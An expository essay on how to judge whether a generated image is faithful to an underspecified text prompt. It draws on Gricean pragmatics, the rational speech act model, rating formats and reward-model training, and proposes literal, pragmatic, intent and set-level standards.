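# What counts as a faithful picture when a text prompt leaves details open

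## What a text prompt leaves open and what a picture must settle

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Faithfulness is how well the picture matches the prompt, as distinct from how attractive or realistic it looks. Engineers also call this alignment or prompt adherence. Researchers measure faithfulness to compare generators, and companies use people's judgments of pictures to improve the next generator. Measuring it is difficult because almost no prompt has only one correct picture. "A dog on a sofa" fits both a black Labrador asleep on a leather sofa and a terrier standing on a green one, and most people would accept either. A prompt is underdetermined when several visibly different pictures satisfy it equally well.

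Even among pictures that fit the prompt, people judge some to be more faithful than others, and they do not always agree on which.

### Six pictures for one prompt

Suppose that a generator returns six candidates for "a dog on a sofa".

| Picture | Do the words hold of it? | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One dog lying on the seat | Yes | None to speak of |
| Two dogs | Yes | Implicature |
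| One dog and a cat | Yes | Implicature |
| A dog with its front paws on the seat and its hind legs on the floor | Unclear | Vagueness |
| A dog with three legs | Yes | Default inference |
| A stuffed toy dog | Depends on the sense of "dog" | Ambiguity |

Whether the two-dog picture is faithful depends on whether the prompt is read literally or pragmatically. On the literal reading, a prompt means what its words state, so one or more dogs satisfy "a dog". The pragmatic reading adds what people would take a cooperative speaker to mean, so "a dog" means one dog. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) uses two invented speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, who give incomplete instructions. A listener who fills the gaps in the sensible way does well with Pia but often goes wrong with Lisa. People who type prompts aren't identified as one kind of speaker or the other.

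The two readings of "a dog" differ by an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "There's a dog on the sofa; in fact there are two." We infer that there is only one dog because someone who wanted two could easily have written "two dogs". The cat is an addition, meaning visible content that the prompt did not ask for. Similar reasoning counts against it, since a person who wanted a cat would probably have mentioned it. But this reasoning can't rule out everything unmentioned, because the same picture also shows a wall, a floor and perhaps a lamp, and nobody minds them. A rater who objects to the cat but not the lamp is relying on some idea of which things a speaker would have bothered to name, and that idea is much harder to write down than a rule about number.

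Even a literal reading doesn't settle whether the dog that is half on the sofa counts as "on" it. The word is vague, meaning that no sharp boundary separates the cases where it applies from those where it does not, so two people can agree on exactly where the dog is and still disagree about whether it is "on" the sofa. Adjectives of degree are vague in the same way. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, ask how tall a "tall person" has to be, and point out that the standard of comparison may differ between Japan and South Africa.

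A three-legged dog is a dog, and the prompt does not mention legs. Someone who marks the picture down is making a default inference, the assumption that unmentioned details are normal for the kind of thing named. A speaker can cancel this inference too ("a dog with three legs on a sofa"), but it depends more on knowledge of dogs than on the speaker's choice of words. Defaults cover many other details. Hutchinson and colleagues ask whether a picture should show people clothed when the prompt does not mention clothing, and note that "a monkey cutting a cake" implies something to cut with. Some defaults vary from country to country, such as what counts as breakfast or as a pet. A viewer may also take the dog's missing leg for a mistake by the generator, in which case the complaint is about how well the program draws and only indirectly about the prompt.

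The stuffed dog is a case of ambiguity. "Dog" names an animal, but people also use it for a toy dog, and a rater who has only the animal in mind will say that the picture fails even on the literal reading. Ambiguity differs from vagueness in that an ambiguous word has separate senses, each of which may be precise. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of "bat", which can mean the flying mammal or the sports implement. They also give a case close to the toy dog, "a painting of a horse", which may call for a picture in the style of a painting or for a scene containing a framed painting. Sentence structure can also be ambiguous. In "a dog on a sofa with spots", either the dog or the sofa may have the spots.

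Hutchinson and colleagues sort the gaps in prompts into categories such as word sense, sentence structure, unmarked defaults and implied objects. A separate group covers features of the picture itself that nobody specifies, such as style and viewpoint. They have no category for implicature, although it decides the case of the two dogs.

### What a picture has to show

The prompt leaves breed, colour and posture open, but an ordinary picture has to settle them. In *Sensation and Perception*, the philosopher Dretske (1981) explained the difference with a cup of coffee. The statement "The cup has coffee in it" gives no more specific information about the cup. A photograph that conveys the same fact also shows roughly how much coffee there is and the cup's size, shape and colour. Dretske says the statement carries the information in digital form, because it carries nothing about the cup beyond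 what the fact already includes. The photograph carries it in analog form, embedded in more specific information. Dretske's other examples concern relations. One can state that a yellow ball is between a red ball and a blue one without revealing which is on the left, but a picture has to put one of them there. Similarly, a picture of a dog on a sofa has to put the dog at one end, at the other, or somewhere between.

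Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, use the term "specificity" for the way graphical systems force their users to represent certain classes of information, such as spatial relations. They add that conventions of interpretation can restore some of the lost abstraction. For example, a "no dogs" sign shows one dog with a particular outline, but people understand it to ban any number of dogs of any build.

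A picture must settle some details but can leave others open. Hopkins, in *Explaining Depiction*, argues that a picture cannot show something as simply a table. It must show, say, a three-legged table with a square top, seen from some point of view. Yet no picture fixes the table's shape completely, and a charcoal drawing may be neutral about colour. Hopkins cites a dissenting view from Daniel Dennett, who held that a picture leaves a table's shape open only when it gives the table some property that obscures the shape.

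Removing detail from a picture, or drawing it in a sketchy style, makes it less specific. Kulvicki (2014), in *Images, Generally Speaking*, describes how a photograph without its hues no longer represents the colours of the scene, a blurred one represents less about fine shape, and a cropped one covers only part of the scene. People can still interpret each result as a picture, whereas a random crop of a written inscription usually leaves nonsense. A sketchy style can also omit details. An ordinary stick picture of a person can leave open whether the person is male or female, clothed or unclothed, an example that Lacey, in *iff illocutions*, reports from the debate over mental images.

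Parts of the scene may also be out of sight. Fink (2019), in *How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams?*, counts thirteen stripes in a drawing of a cartoon tiger and notes that the drawing does not settle how many the tiger has, because some of its body is hidden. Similarly, a picture of a dog lying on one of its legs shows only three legs, but it is not a picture of a three-legged dog, and viewers assume by default that the dog has a fourth. The three-legged candidate can divide opinion only if it clearly shows that a leg is missing.

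Hutchinson and colleagues draw two strategies for generators from these facts. One is to make the picture about as open as the prompt, with blurred backgrounds, stick figures, or people who face away from the viewer. The other is to return a varied set of pictures that covers the possible interpretations. They consider the set more practical, since many ambiguities have no visual counterpart. For example, no amount of blur makes a picture neutral between the two kinds of bat. The number of dogs is almost as hard to leave open. A crop or a cushion might hide whether there is a second dog, but a sharp picture of the whole sofa shows one dog or two. A generator that returns a single sharp picture therefore has to settle the number, which the literal reading leaves open. It also has to add many details that the user never mentioned, so a rule that penalised every addition would fail every picture.

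### How people rate faithfulness

A faithfulness rating is a person's judgment of how well an image matches its prompt. Researchers try to separate it from judgments of quality. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), for instance, distinguishes alignment, how well the image matches the text, from fidelity, how much it looks like a real photo. The format used to collect ratings can favour one reading of the prompt over another.

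In the yes/no format, a rater sees the image and the text and decides whether they match. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) instructs raters to describe the image in their heads and compare that description with the text. Most people would describe the two-dog picture as "two dogs on a sofa", which is not the prompt, so this instruction probably pushes them towards the pragmatic reading. Some yes/no tasks add a third option, as in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), where raters chose between "good", "bad" and "skip". They had to choose "bad" if the image quality was poor enough to affect the match, so a rater who took the missing leg for a drawing error could reject the three-legged dog on that ground.

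A graded scale, usually of five points, lets raters express partial success. For *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), three people scored each image. If their scores differed by two points or more, others scored it again, and the final label was the average over three to six raters. Averaging hides disagreements like the one over the two dogs. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 have the same mean as three scores of 4, though the first set may come from two literal readers and one pragmatic reader, and the second from three people with the same mild doubt. *EvalMuse-40K* added the extra round to reduce subjective bias, which treats the split as noise, but it might equally be a real difference in how people read the prompt.

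A checklist breaks the prompt into small questions: Is there a dog? Is there a sofa? Is the dog on the sofa? The score is the share of questions answered "yes". The two-dog picture passes all three, and so does the picture with the cat, because no question mentions a cat. A checklist therefore tends to favour the literal reading unless its writer adds a question such as "Is there exactly one dog?" In a related format, raters judge the prompt word by word and must decide whether a second dog makes "a" wrong.

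In the last common format, the rater chooses between two images. The wording of the question matters a good deal. Raters in *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024) answered "Which image do you prefer?" in one task and "Which image better reflects the caption above them?" in another, and only the second question is about faithfulness. A choice between images can also reveal a preference that a yes/no task would miss. Someone who accepts both the one-dog and the two-dog picture as matches may still pick the single dog when the two are side by side. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected ratings for the same prompts in four of these formats (graded scale, word by word, checklist and side by side) to compare the outcomes.

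Many of the prompts used for ratings come from compositional benchmarks, which are test sets used to check whether the objects, attributes, counts and relations in a prompt appear correctly in the image. A typical prompt would be "two red cups to the left of a plate". People can do the checking, but often software does it, and then the designer has to decide in advance whether an image with two dogs matches the prompt "a dog".

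### From ratings to a trained generator

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers train a model to predict them. This reward model takes an image and a prompt and returns a single number, which is higher for images people are expected to prefer. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training procedure. People see two images for the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model is then adjusted until the chosen image tends to score higher, using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons.

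Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the generator makes several images for a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest, which leaves the generator unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes many images, and training adjusts it so that high-scoring kinds of image become more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original generator. If the reward model scores one dog above two, selection discards two-dog pictures after the generator has made them, while reinforcement learning makes the generator less likely to produce them.

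*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Arena that combines user votes with checklists. The team began with about 5 million votes in which users chose between two images, drawn from the output of more than 100 generators. They used the votes to train a reward model on top of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Because such votes record overall preference, the team added a checklist reward, in which a vision-language model rather than a person answers an average of about 18 questions per prompt. The questions cover only what the prompt mentions or implies. A further checklist penalises unrequested content, but only for prompts that an automatic classifier labels "strict". Other prompts, such as "cat in red moccasins", are labelled "open".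 If "a dog on a sofa" is also labelled open, as seems likely, that checklist would not penalise an unrequested cat. The prompt might not even have reached the training set, because the team filtered out prompts that were extremely short or generic.

The first question is whether people favour a picture because it fits the words or because it fits what they take the words to mean. The second is what reward models learn from those choices. A model that gives a high score to the picture of a single dog may have learned how people use "a dog", or it may have learned that raters like uncluttered pictures. In the latter case, it would favour the single dog even when the prompt was "two dogs on a sofa".

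## How a prompt conveys more than it states

A reader who rejects a picture of two dogs for the prompt "a dog on a sofa" has inferred that it should show only one dog, a conclusion that the words alone do not support. Philosophers and linguists have several accounts of how people reach such conclusions, most of them designed for statements in conversation. The accounts differ on how much of the conclusion is part of the words' meaning, and therefore on which pictures a strictly literal reader would reject.

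### Grice's maxims

*Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes John Stuart Mill's 1867 description of the basic inference. If a speaker mentions seeing some of a person's children, the hearer can infer that the speaker did not see all of them, because a speaker who had seen them all would probably have said so. Mill added that the hearer must also assume the speaker knew whether those were all the children.

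In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) turned this kind of observation into a general theory. He separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates. In his opening example, someone asks how a friend is doing in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker hasn't said that the friend is the sort of person who might steal, but the hearer may well gather it.

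In his explanation, Grice assumes that conversation is cooperative. His Cooperative Principle tells speakers to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at each stage. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle. The Quantity maxims call for as much information as the purpose requires and no more, the Quality maxims for truth and adequate evidence, the Relation maxim for relevance, and the Manner maxims for clarity, brevity and order. The linguist Levinson (2000), in *Maxim*, compares the maxims to a recipe for achieving conversational goals rather than to moral or legal rules.

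A hearer finds an implicature by working out what the speaker must think if the speaker is following the maxims. Suppose two people are planning a holiday in France and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the questioner needs. A cooperative speaker would say so little only if saying more meant guessing, so the reply implicates that the speaker does not know the town. Grice insisted that extra meaning counts as a conversational implicature only if the hearer can back up the intuition with an argument of this kind.

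Grice also discussed what the word "a" suggests about ownership. If someone reports that a man went into a house and found a tortoise inside the front door, hearers assume that the house was not the man's own. "I broke a finger yesterday" suggests that the finger was the speaker's, while "I have been sitting in a car all morning" suggests nothing about whose car it was. Grice thought it would be a mistake to give "a" three senses to cover these cases. He preferred a single meaning, and held that hearers make the assumption about the house because the speaker was not specific where they would expect it. Extended to number, his argument favours a single literal meaning for "a dog", at least one dog, and leaves the restriction to one dog to implicature.

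Grice called implicatures like the one about the house "generalized", because the wording normally carries them unless something in the context prevents it. The suggestion about the bank employee is "particularized", because it depends on that conversation. A short prompt typed into an empty box has very little surrounding conversation, so a reader has to rely mainly on generalized implicatures.

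### From nine maxims to two principles or three

Linguists have disputed the number of maxims ever since. *Conversational implicature* (Allott, 2018) reports that Horn reduced Grice's list to two principles and Levinson to three, while Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory replaced it with one. Horn's and Levinson's versions are useful for prompts because they separate two opposing inferences.

Horn's *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language* builds on the linguist George Zipf's idea that speakers want to save effort and hearers want enough information. Horn's Q Principle, which protects the hearer, is that speakers should say as much as they can. Hearers can therefore infer that a stronger statement doesn't hold, an inference called a scalar implicature. For example, "Some men are chauvinists" conveys that, as far as the speaker knows, not all are. Horn's R Principle,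 which protects the speaker, is that speakers should say no more than necessary, so hearers can add details the speaker left out as obvious. Grice's house example fits the Q Principle naturally, and his finger example fits the R Principle.

Horn also describes a "division of pragmatic labor", in which a short, ordinary expression suggests the typical situation and a longer or less usual one suggests the remaining situations. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests a direct killing, whereas "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests an indirect one. Similarly, someone who asks for "pale red" probably does not want pink, so a pink sofa would be a poor answer to the prompt "a dog on a pale red sofa", even though pink is a pale red.

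Levinson set out his version in the book *Presumptive Meanings* (2000). According to Green, in *Presumptive Meanings*, a review of that book, it has three heuristics:

- Q: "What isn't said, isn't."
- I: "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified."
- M: "What's said in an abnormal way, isn't normal."

Levinson illustrates them with toy blocks that may be cones, pyramids or cubes, and red or blue. If a speaker says "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube", the hearer can infer by Q that there is no cone on the red cube. If the speaker says "The blue pyramid is on the red cube", the hearer can infer by I that the pyramid is an ordinary one and rests directly on the cube. M applies if the speaker instead says that a "blue cuboid block" is "supported by" the red cube, which suggests that the block is not strictly a cube or is not resting on the red cube in the usual way.

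The cat in the third candidate picture for "a dog on a sofa" is like the missing cone. Levinson's Q heuristic gives a reason to object to the cat but not the lamp. "Cat" contrasts with "dog", so a reader can ask why the user did not mention a cat, while "lamp" belongs to no set that the prompt brings to mind. The heuristic works in the blocks example because Levinson fixes the contrasts beforehand, and a review on LINGUIST List notes how heavily it relies on them. But no one has fixed the contrasts for a living room. A second animal is an obvious contrast and a person may be one, but it's unclear whether a newspaper on the sofa would be.

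### "One dog" step by step

The restriction to one dog follows from Grice's first maxim of Quantity, or from Horn's or Levinson's Q, in five steps.

1. The literal content of "a dog on a sofa" is that at least one dog is on a sofa. Schlangen (2019), in *Natural Language Semantics With Pictures*, treats an image as the situation that makes a sentence true or false, and observes that an indefinite phrase such as "brown window" fits its object even if the image contains others of the type. A picture of two dogs therefore makes the sentence true.
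2. The user could have written "two dogs on a sofa". This alternative is about as short and is stronger: whenever it is true, the original is true as well, but not the other way round.
3. A cooperative user gives as much information as the purpose requires. If the user had two dogs in mind and the number mattered, the stronger phrase would have been the one to use.
4. The user did not use it, so the reader concludes that the user did not have two or more dogs in mind.
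5. At least one dog, and not two or more, leaves exactly one.

Step 4 depends on the unstated assumption that Mill pointed out. The user's choice of phrase shows only that the user was not in a position to use the stronger one, or had no reason to. The reader concludes "not two" by assuming that the user had settled on a number.

Negative sentences support step 1. If "a dog" meant exactly one dog, a sofa with two dogs on it would be "a sofa without a dog", which nobody would accept. Similarly, when a hotel charges extra for guests with a dog, a guest with two is not exempt. In both cases "a dog" covers two, as the literal reading predicts.

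The other standard test is cancellation. A speaker can add "in fact two" after "a dog" without contradiction, but not after "exactly one dog". The test is only suggestive, and Allott warns that none of the usual marks of an implicature is fail-safe. A speaker can also follow "There's a bat in the shed" with "I mean the sports kind", which clarifies an ambiguous word but doesn't cancel an implicature.

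Context can prevent the inference without any explicit cancellation. A picture of a street with three parked cars seems a reasonable response to "a street with a car", and certainly a better one than two dogs for "a dog on a sofa". The derivation has the same steps in both cases, so something else must weaken the conclusion. Perhaps step 3 fails because a person who asks for a street with a car rarely cares how many there are, or perhaps readers know that streets with cars usually have several. Levinson's ranking of the heuristics doesn't obviously help. As Green reports it, Q takes precedence over M, and M over I, so "one car" should override the stereotype of a street with several, unless knowledge about streets counts as context that blocks Q from the start.

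### The inference as a calculation

The rational speech act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, puts such background knowledge into the derivation as a probability. It has three parts. A literal listener knows only which statements are true in which states of the world and how probable each state is beforehand. A speaker chooses words according to how well they would guide that listener to the right state. A pragmatic listener then reasons back from the speaker's words to the state. In symbols, with *u* for the utterance and *s* for the state:

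- Literal listener: L₀(s | u) is proportional to P(s) if *u* is true in *s*, and is 0 otherwise.
- Speaker: S₁(u | s) is proportional to L₀(s | u)^α × e^(−α × cost(u)).
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) is proportional to S₁(u | s) × P(s).

The number α stands for the speaker's rationality. The higher it is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most informative phrase.

A simple example has two equally probable states, one dog and two dogs, and two equally costly utterances, "a dog" and "two dogs", with α = 1. "A dog" is true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. "Two dogs" is true only when there are two dogs, so the listener gives that state a probability of 1. A speaker who sees one dog can only say "a dog". A speaker who sees two weighs "a dog" and "two dogs" in the ratio 1/2 to 1, so says "a dog" a third of the time. A pragmatic listener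 who hears "a dog" therefore gives one dog a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

| | "a dog" | "two dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability that there is one dog | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance that a speaker who sees one dog uses the phrase | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that a speaker who sees two dogs uses the phrase | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability that there is one dog | 3/4 | 0 |

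With α = 4 the last figure for "a dog" rises to 17/18, which is close to Grice's all-or-nothing conclusion.

The result depends on the prior probabilities. If *q* is the prior probability of two dogs, then with α = 1 and equal costs the pragmatic listener gives two dogs a probability of *q*² after hearing "a dog". With equal priors, the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Now suppose that nine in ten streets with cars have more than one. Hearing "a street with a car" lowers the probability of several cars only from 0.9 to 0.81, so the listener still expects several. The same reasoning therefore supports "one" much more strongly for dogs on sofas than for cars on streets. The model can also represent indifference to number if the modeller groups together the states that the speaker does not care to distinguish.

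The result also depends on which alternatives the modeller allows. If "exactly one dog" is added with no penalty for its length, a speaker who sees one dog will say "a dog" only a third of the time, just like a speaker who sees two, and the pragmatic listener's probability of one dog returns to 1/2. The user didn't say "two dogs", which is evidence against two, but they also didn't say "exactly one dog", which is equally strong evidence against one. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. A common solution, due to Roni Katzir, admits only alternatives that are no more complex than what the speaker said, which excludes "exactly one dog". The rational speech act model can instead penalise the longer phrase. If the penalty cuts the phrase's weight to a quarter, the probability of one dog rises to 2/3.

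Modellers usually write the list of alternatives by hand, which is impractical for open-ended prompts. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, let language models propose the alternatives and kept the reasoning steps in explicit rules. In three case studies, the language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives. In evaluating them, the models did better at intuitive judgments than at measures defined by theory. So software can probably supply "two dogs" or "a dog and a cat" as alternatives to what the user wrote, but assigning each the right values for effort and probability is harder.

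Even with good numbers, 3/4 is only the probability that the user meant one dog. Turning it into a faithfulness rating requires a further assumption about how raters rate a picture that has a one-in-four chance of being what the user had in mind.

### Number words and plurals

Linguists disagree about what "three dogs on a sofa" literally means. In his early work, Horn analysed number words the same way as "some". On this view, "three dogs" literally means at least three, and "exactly three" is a scalar implicature that arises because the speaker did not say "four". A speaker can say "three dogs, in fact four" without contradiction, which supports this view.

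But number words differ from "some" in ways that Horn later acknowledged. Someone with three dogs can answer "Do you have two dogs?" with "No, three." Someone whose dogs are all asleep can hardly answer "Are some of your dogs asleep?" with "No, all of them." If "two" literally meant "at least two," the first "no" would be as odd as the second.

The linguist Christopher Kennedy concluded that the exact reading is part of a number word's meaning. On his account, "Three dogs are on the sofa" is true when the largest number of dogs on the sofa is three. He attributes the "at least" reading to the way number words combine with words such as "must" and "need". For example, "You need three stamps" can mean that three is the smallest number that will do, so having four is fine. Benjamin Spector, in *Bare Numerals and Scalar Implicatures* (2013), compared the main theories and favoured a version in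 which number words are ambiguous between "at least" and "exactly".

A picture of four dogs for the prompt "three dogs" is therefore literally faithful on Horn's early view, literally unfaithful on Kennedy's, and faithful on one of the two senses that Spector gives "three". A person or program that rejects the picture may be reading the prompt literally or pragmatically, depending on which view is right. "A dog" is a clearer test, because the example of the sofa without a dog gives strong grounds for the literal meaning "at least one".

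The derivation for "a dog" holds whichever side of the dispute is right, but it needs a small change if "two dogs" means exactly two. Ruling out "two dogs" then leaves open three or more, so the reader also has to rule out "three dogs", "four dogs" and so on in the same way.

Plurals without a number word raise a similar problem. "Dogs on a sofa" suggests more than one dog, but "There are no dogs on the sofa" is false if there is just one. Someone with one dog who is asked "Do you have dogs?" would normally answer "yes". These cases suggest that "dogs" literally means one or more. If so, it means the same as "a dog", but a scalar implicature needs one phrase to be stronger than the other.

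In Spector's solution, "a dog" first conveys exactly one dog by implicature. The reader then compares "dogs" with this enriched meaning and infers that the user wanted more than one, since a user who wanted exactly one would have written "a dog". Other linguists instead give the plural a separate sense, "more than one". If Spector is right, a strictly literal reader has to accept a single dog for "dogs on a sofa", which most people would probably find stranger than accepting two for "a dog".

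### Details that go without saying

The objection to the three-legged dog follows from Levinson's I-principle, or Horn's R-principle, by which a plain description calls for a normal instance. The derivations above do not explain it, because the user did not pass over a stronger phrase such as "a four-legged dog", which hardly anyone would think of writing. The principle also bears on the dog with only its front paws on the seat, since a dog on a sofa normally has its whole body there.

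When a prompt leaves out a detail, a reader using Q infers that it is absent, like the second dog, while a reader using I infers that it is present and normal, like the fourth leg. Which one applies depends on whether people would mention the detail (Q) or take it for granted (I).

Logicians can write down such defaults as rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* gives Raymond Reiter's rule from 1980: given A, conclude C if it is consistent to assume B. For the dog, A is "this is a dog", and both B and C are "it has four legs". If the prompt adds "with three legs", the reader withdraws the conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic an added premise never removes a conclusion.

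According to the same entry, scholars disagree about whether people use defaults at all. Levinson holds that some meanings arise from the form of words, independently of context, and that readers can reach them before they finish the sentence. Sperber, Wilson and Carston hold that readers reach such meanings only by inference from context. "A street with a car" shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. The reader accepts a picture with three cars whether they first took the phrase to mean "one car" and then dropped the idea, or never had the idea.

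Lin and Parikh (2015) represented defaults numerically in *Don't Just Listen, Use Your Imagination*. Their program answered questions about short texts by first composing a clip-art scene for each one. It learned from 10,020 scenes of a boy and a girl in a park, which people had made from 58 pieces of clip art and then described. In one task, it had to choose which of four sentences was missing from a description. For every possible scene, the program added up scores for the text, the plausibility of the scene, and the match between the two.

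The match score treats mentioned and unmentioned objects differently. For a mentioned object, it depends on how often the object appears in scenes whose descriptions use the noun. For an unmentioned object *k*, it uses the logarithm of

P(*k* is present | the description does not mention *k*)

or of the corresponding probability that *k* is absent. Other default terms cover the poses and expressions of unmentioned people and the relative positions of unmentioned objects.

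This probability combines Q and I, because it depends both on how common an object is and on how often people mention it when it is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cats and lamps each appear in 20 percent of sofa pictures, and that people describing the pictures mention 90 percent of the cats but only 10 percent of the lamps. If a description mentions neither, the picture has about a 2 percent chance of containing a cat and an 18 percent chance of containing a lamp. A scene with an unmentioned cat would therefore score much worse than one with an unmentioned lamp. The statistic replaces the list of contrasts that Levinson's Q requires, if there are enough described pictures to count. It cannot settle the case of the two dogs, because the model treats each piece of clip art only as present or absent.

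Inferring unmentioned objects made little difference to Lin and Parikh's results. On the missing-sentence task, the program with features for the presence of objects was right 47.02 percent of the time, against 46.62 percent for a version that inferred only the objects in the text. On a second task, deciding whether two descriptions fit the same scene, the figures were 95.08 and 95.01 percent. Lin and Parikh suggest that in the second task people had already mentioned most of the objects that mattered. The experiment tested understanding of text and involved no ratings of pictures, so it supports the default terms only as a workable way to represent what a text leaves unstated.

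### Words without a sharp boundary

Vague words need a different treatment because it is uncertain where they stop applying. Most linguists analyse "tall" with a threshold. In Kennedy's version, a person is tall if their height exceeds a standard set by the context, which is high enough for them to stand out among the people under comparison. The comparison group explains why a tall child may be shorter than a short adult, and why the standard might differ between countries, as Hutchinson and colleagues suggested. Not all adjectives of degree depend on a comparison group. For words like "closed" and "straight", Kennedy places the standard at the end of the scale, so a slightly open door is not closed, however open the other doors are.

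A fixed threshold would still be a sharp line, and competent speakers do not know where it is. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman removed this line by treating the threshold as a second unknown in the rational speech act model. On hearing "tall", the pragmatic listener estimates both the person's height and the threshold. A very low threshold is improbable because almost everyone would then be tall, and a speaker would gain little by using the word. A very high one is also improbable because hardly anyone would exceed it, so a speaker could rarely use the word. The listener is left with a range of probable thresholds somewhat above the average height.

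The probability that a given height counts as tall is then the probability that the threshold lies below it, which rises gradually with height. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the threshold is below 180 centimetres and a 90 percent chance that it is below 190. A picture of a 180-centimetre man is then a doubtful fit for "a tall man", while a picture of a 190-centimetre man is a good one. Because the calculation starts from the distribution of heights, a listener who imagines basketball players will put the threshold higher than one who imagines schoolchildren.

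The same model can handle the dog with its hind legs on the floor if "on" has a threshold for how much of the dog the sofa supports. Raters then disagree about the picture because they place the threshold differently. In the model for "a dog", the literal meaning is fixed and only the speaker's intention is uncertain. But pragmatic reasoning helps determine the literal meaning of "tall" or "on", so the reader can't interpret either word literally without first estimating what the user would find worth saying.

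### A description or a request

No scene exists before the generator runs, but these accounts treat the prompt as a report on one. "A dog on a sofa" has the form of a caption, but the user is making a request. Such mismatches are common in speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question but which people treat as a request. Grice admitted that he had worded his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that they needed extending to talk meant to direct what others do.

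He also gave examples of helpful action that fit the candidate pictures. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who asks for a spoon does not want a joke one made of rubber, and someone mixing a cake has no use for a good book at that moment. If "a dog on a sofa" is read as a request, the generator's picture can be judged in the same way. A second dog is more than the user asked for, a stuffed dog is like the rubber spoon, and a cat, like the book, is irrelevant to the task. This standard favors the single dog even if the reader infers nothing from the absence of the phrase "two dogs". Raters' preference for the one-dog picture could therefore come from an implicature, from a norm against giving too much, or from both.

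The change also affects what an omitted detail implies. A speaker who reports that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" implies that they don't know which town. A user who asks for a dog without naming a breed is usually not missing any fact, because the dog doesn't exist yet. The user may have a breed in mind and expect the generator to guess it, or may be content with any. An omission in a request therefore suggests indifference rather than ignorance. If a user who writes "a dog on a sofa" is indifferent to number as well as to breed, step 4 of the derivation stops at "the user did not insist on two", and a picture of two dogs is faithful after all.

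If "three dogs" in a prompt works like the number in Kennedy's treatment of "need", it states the smallest number that will satisfy the user, and a picture of four complies. But in Grice's screws example, the helper who hands over six has complied in that minimal sense and is still unhelpful. Which comparison is right depends on what the picture is for. Four dogs would spoil an illustration for a counting book, but an extra dog might not matter in a park scene.

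Purpose also affects how much people write. Schlangen compares two collections of phrases that pick out objects in photographs. In one, players wrote for a partner who had to find the object, and had a reason to be quick. Their phrases averaged 3.5 words or symbols. In the other, people had no partner and were told to describe the object uniquely, and their phrases averaged 8.3. The same tennis player is "woman in black" in the first collection and "woman in black tank top and shorts holding tennis racket" in the second. The writer of the shorter phrase stopped once the partner could find her, so the phrase does not imply that she has no racket.

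Prompt writers may leave details out because they want to see what the generator comes up with, or because they expect to revise the prompt after the first result. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, as a standard problem for theories built on Grice's principle, that speakers often have other goals. Grice's own account also requires the speaker and the hearer to share the relevant background and to know that they share it. A user who doubts that the generator can infer what is left unsaid may write "only one dog", while a user who trusts it to do so may write "a dog" and mean the same. A rater who sees only the prompt and the picture usually can't tell which kind of user wrote the prompt.

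## Four standards for a faithful picture

Raters can agree about everything a picture shows and still disagree about whether it is faithful, because they compare it with different things. One rater may check the two-dog picture against the words "a dog on a sofa", while another tries to guess whether the user would be happy with it. Four standards cover most of these disagreements:

- Literal: the picture makes the prompt's stated content true.
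- Pragmatic: the picture also respects what the prompt implicates and the normal defaults.
- Intent: the picture is what this user wanted, whatever the words say.
- Set-level: repeated pictures for one prompt cover the range that the prompt leaves open, so no single picture can pass or fail.

### Scenes, descriptions and pictures

The standards are easier to state exactly using the broader framework in which Hutchinson and colleagues placed their catalogue of gaps in prompts. They call a small fragment of a real or imagined world a "scene", which a text can describe and a picture can depict. Both are acts of communication that give incomplete information, though they leave out different things, so a prompt and a picture can each fit many scenes. A picture of one dog on a sofa, for instance, fits scenes with a second dog behind the camera as well as scenes without one.

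They also argue that "text-to-image" covers a family of tasks, because the name implies only that a text goes in and a picture comes out. A description of a portrait of Michelle Obama might mention that she is seated and looking at the viewer, while a caption might give her year and place of birth, which the portrait doesn't show. Hutchinson and colleagues want developers to be clear about which relation between text and picture (or "coherence") they are aiming for, and which visual styles are valid. The four standards apply to one task in this family, in which the picture should depict the scene the prompt describes.

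A picture meets the literal standard if it shows a scene in L, the set of scenes that the prompt's words describe accurately. It meets the pragmatic standard if the scene is in P, the set a reader arrives at after applying implicatures and defaults. For "a dog on a sofa", P is a smaller set inside L. A picture meets the intent standard if the scene is in U, the set of scenes that would satisfy this user. U can lie entirely outside L. For example, a user who wants a white Great Dane with black patches, but thinks the breed is called a Dalmatian, will be unhappy with every accurate picture of a Dalmatian. The set-level standard compares a whole batch of pictures with L or P.

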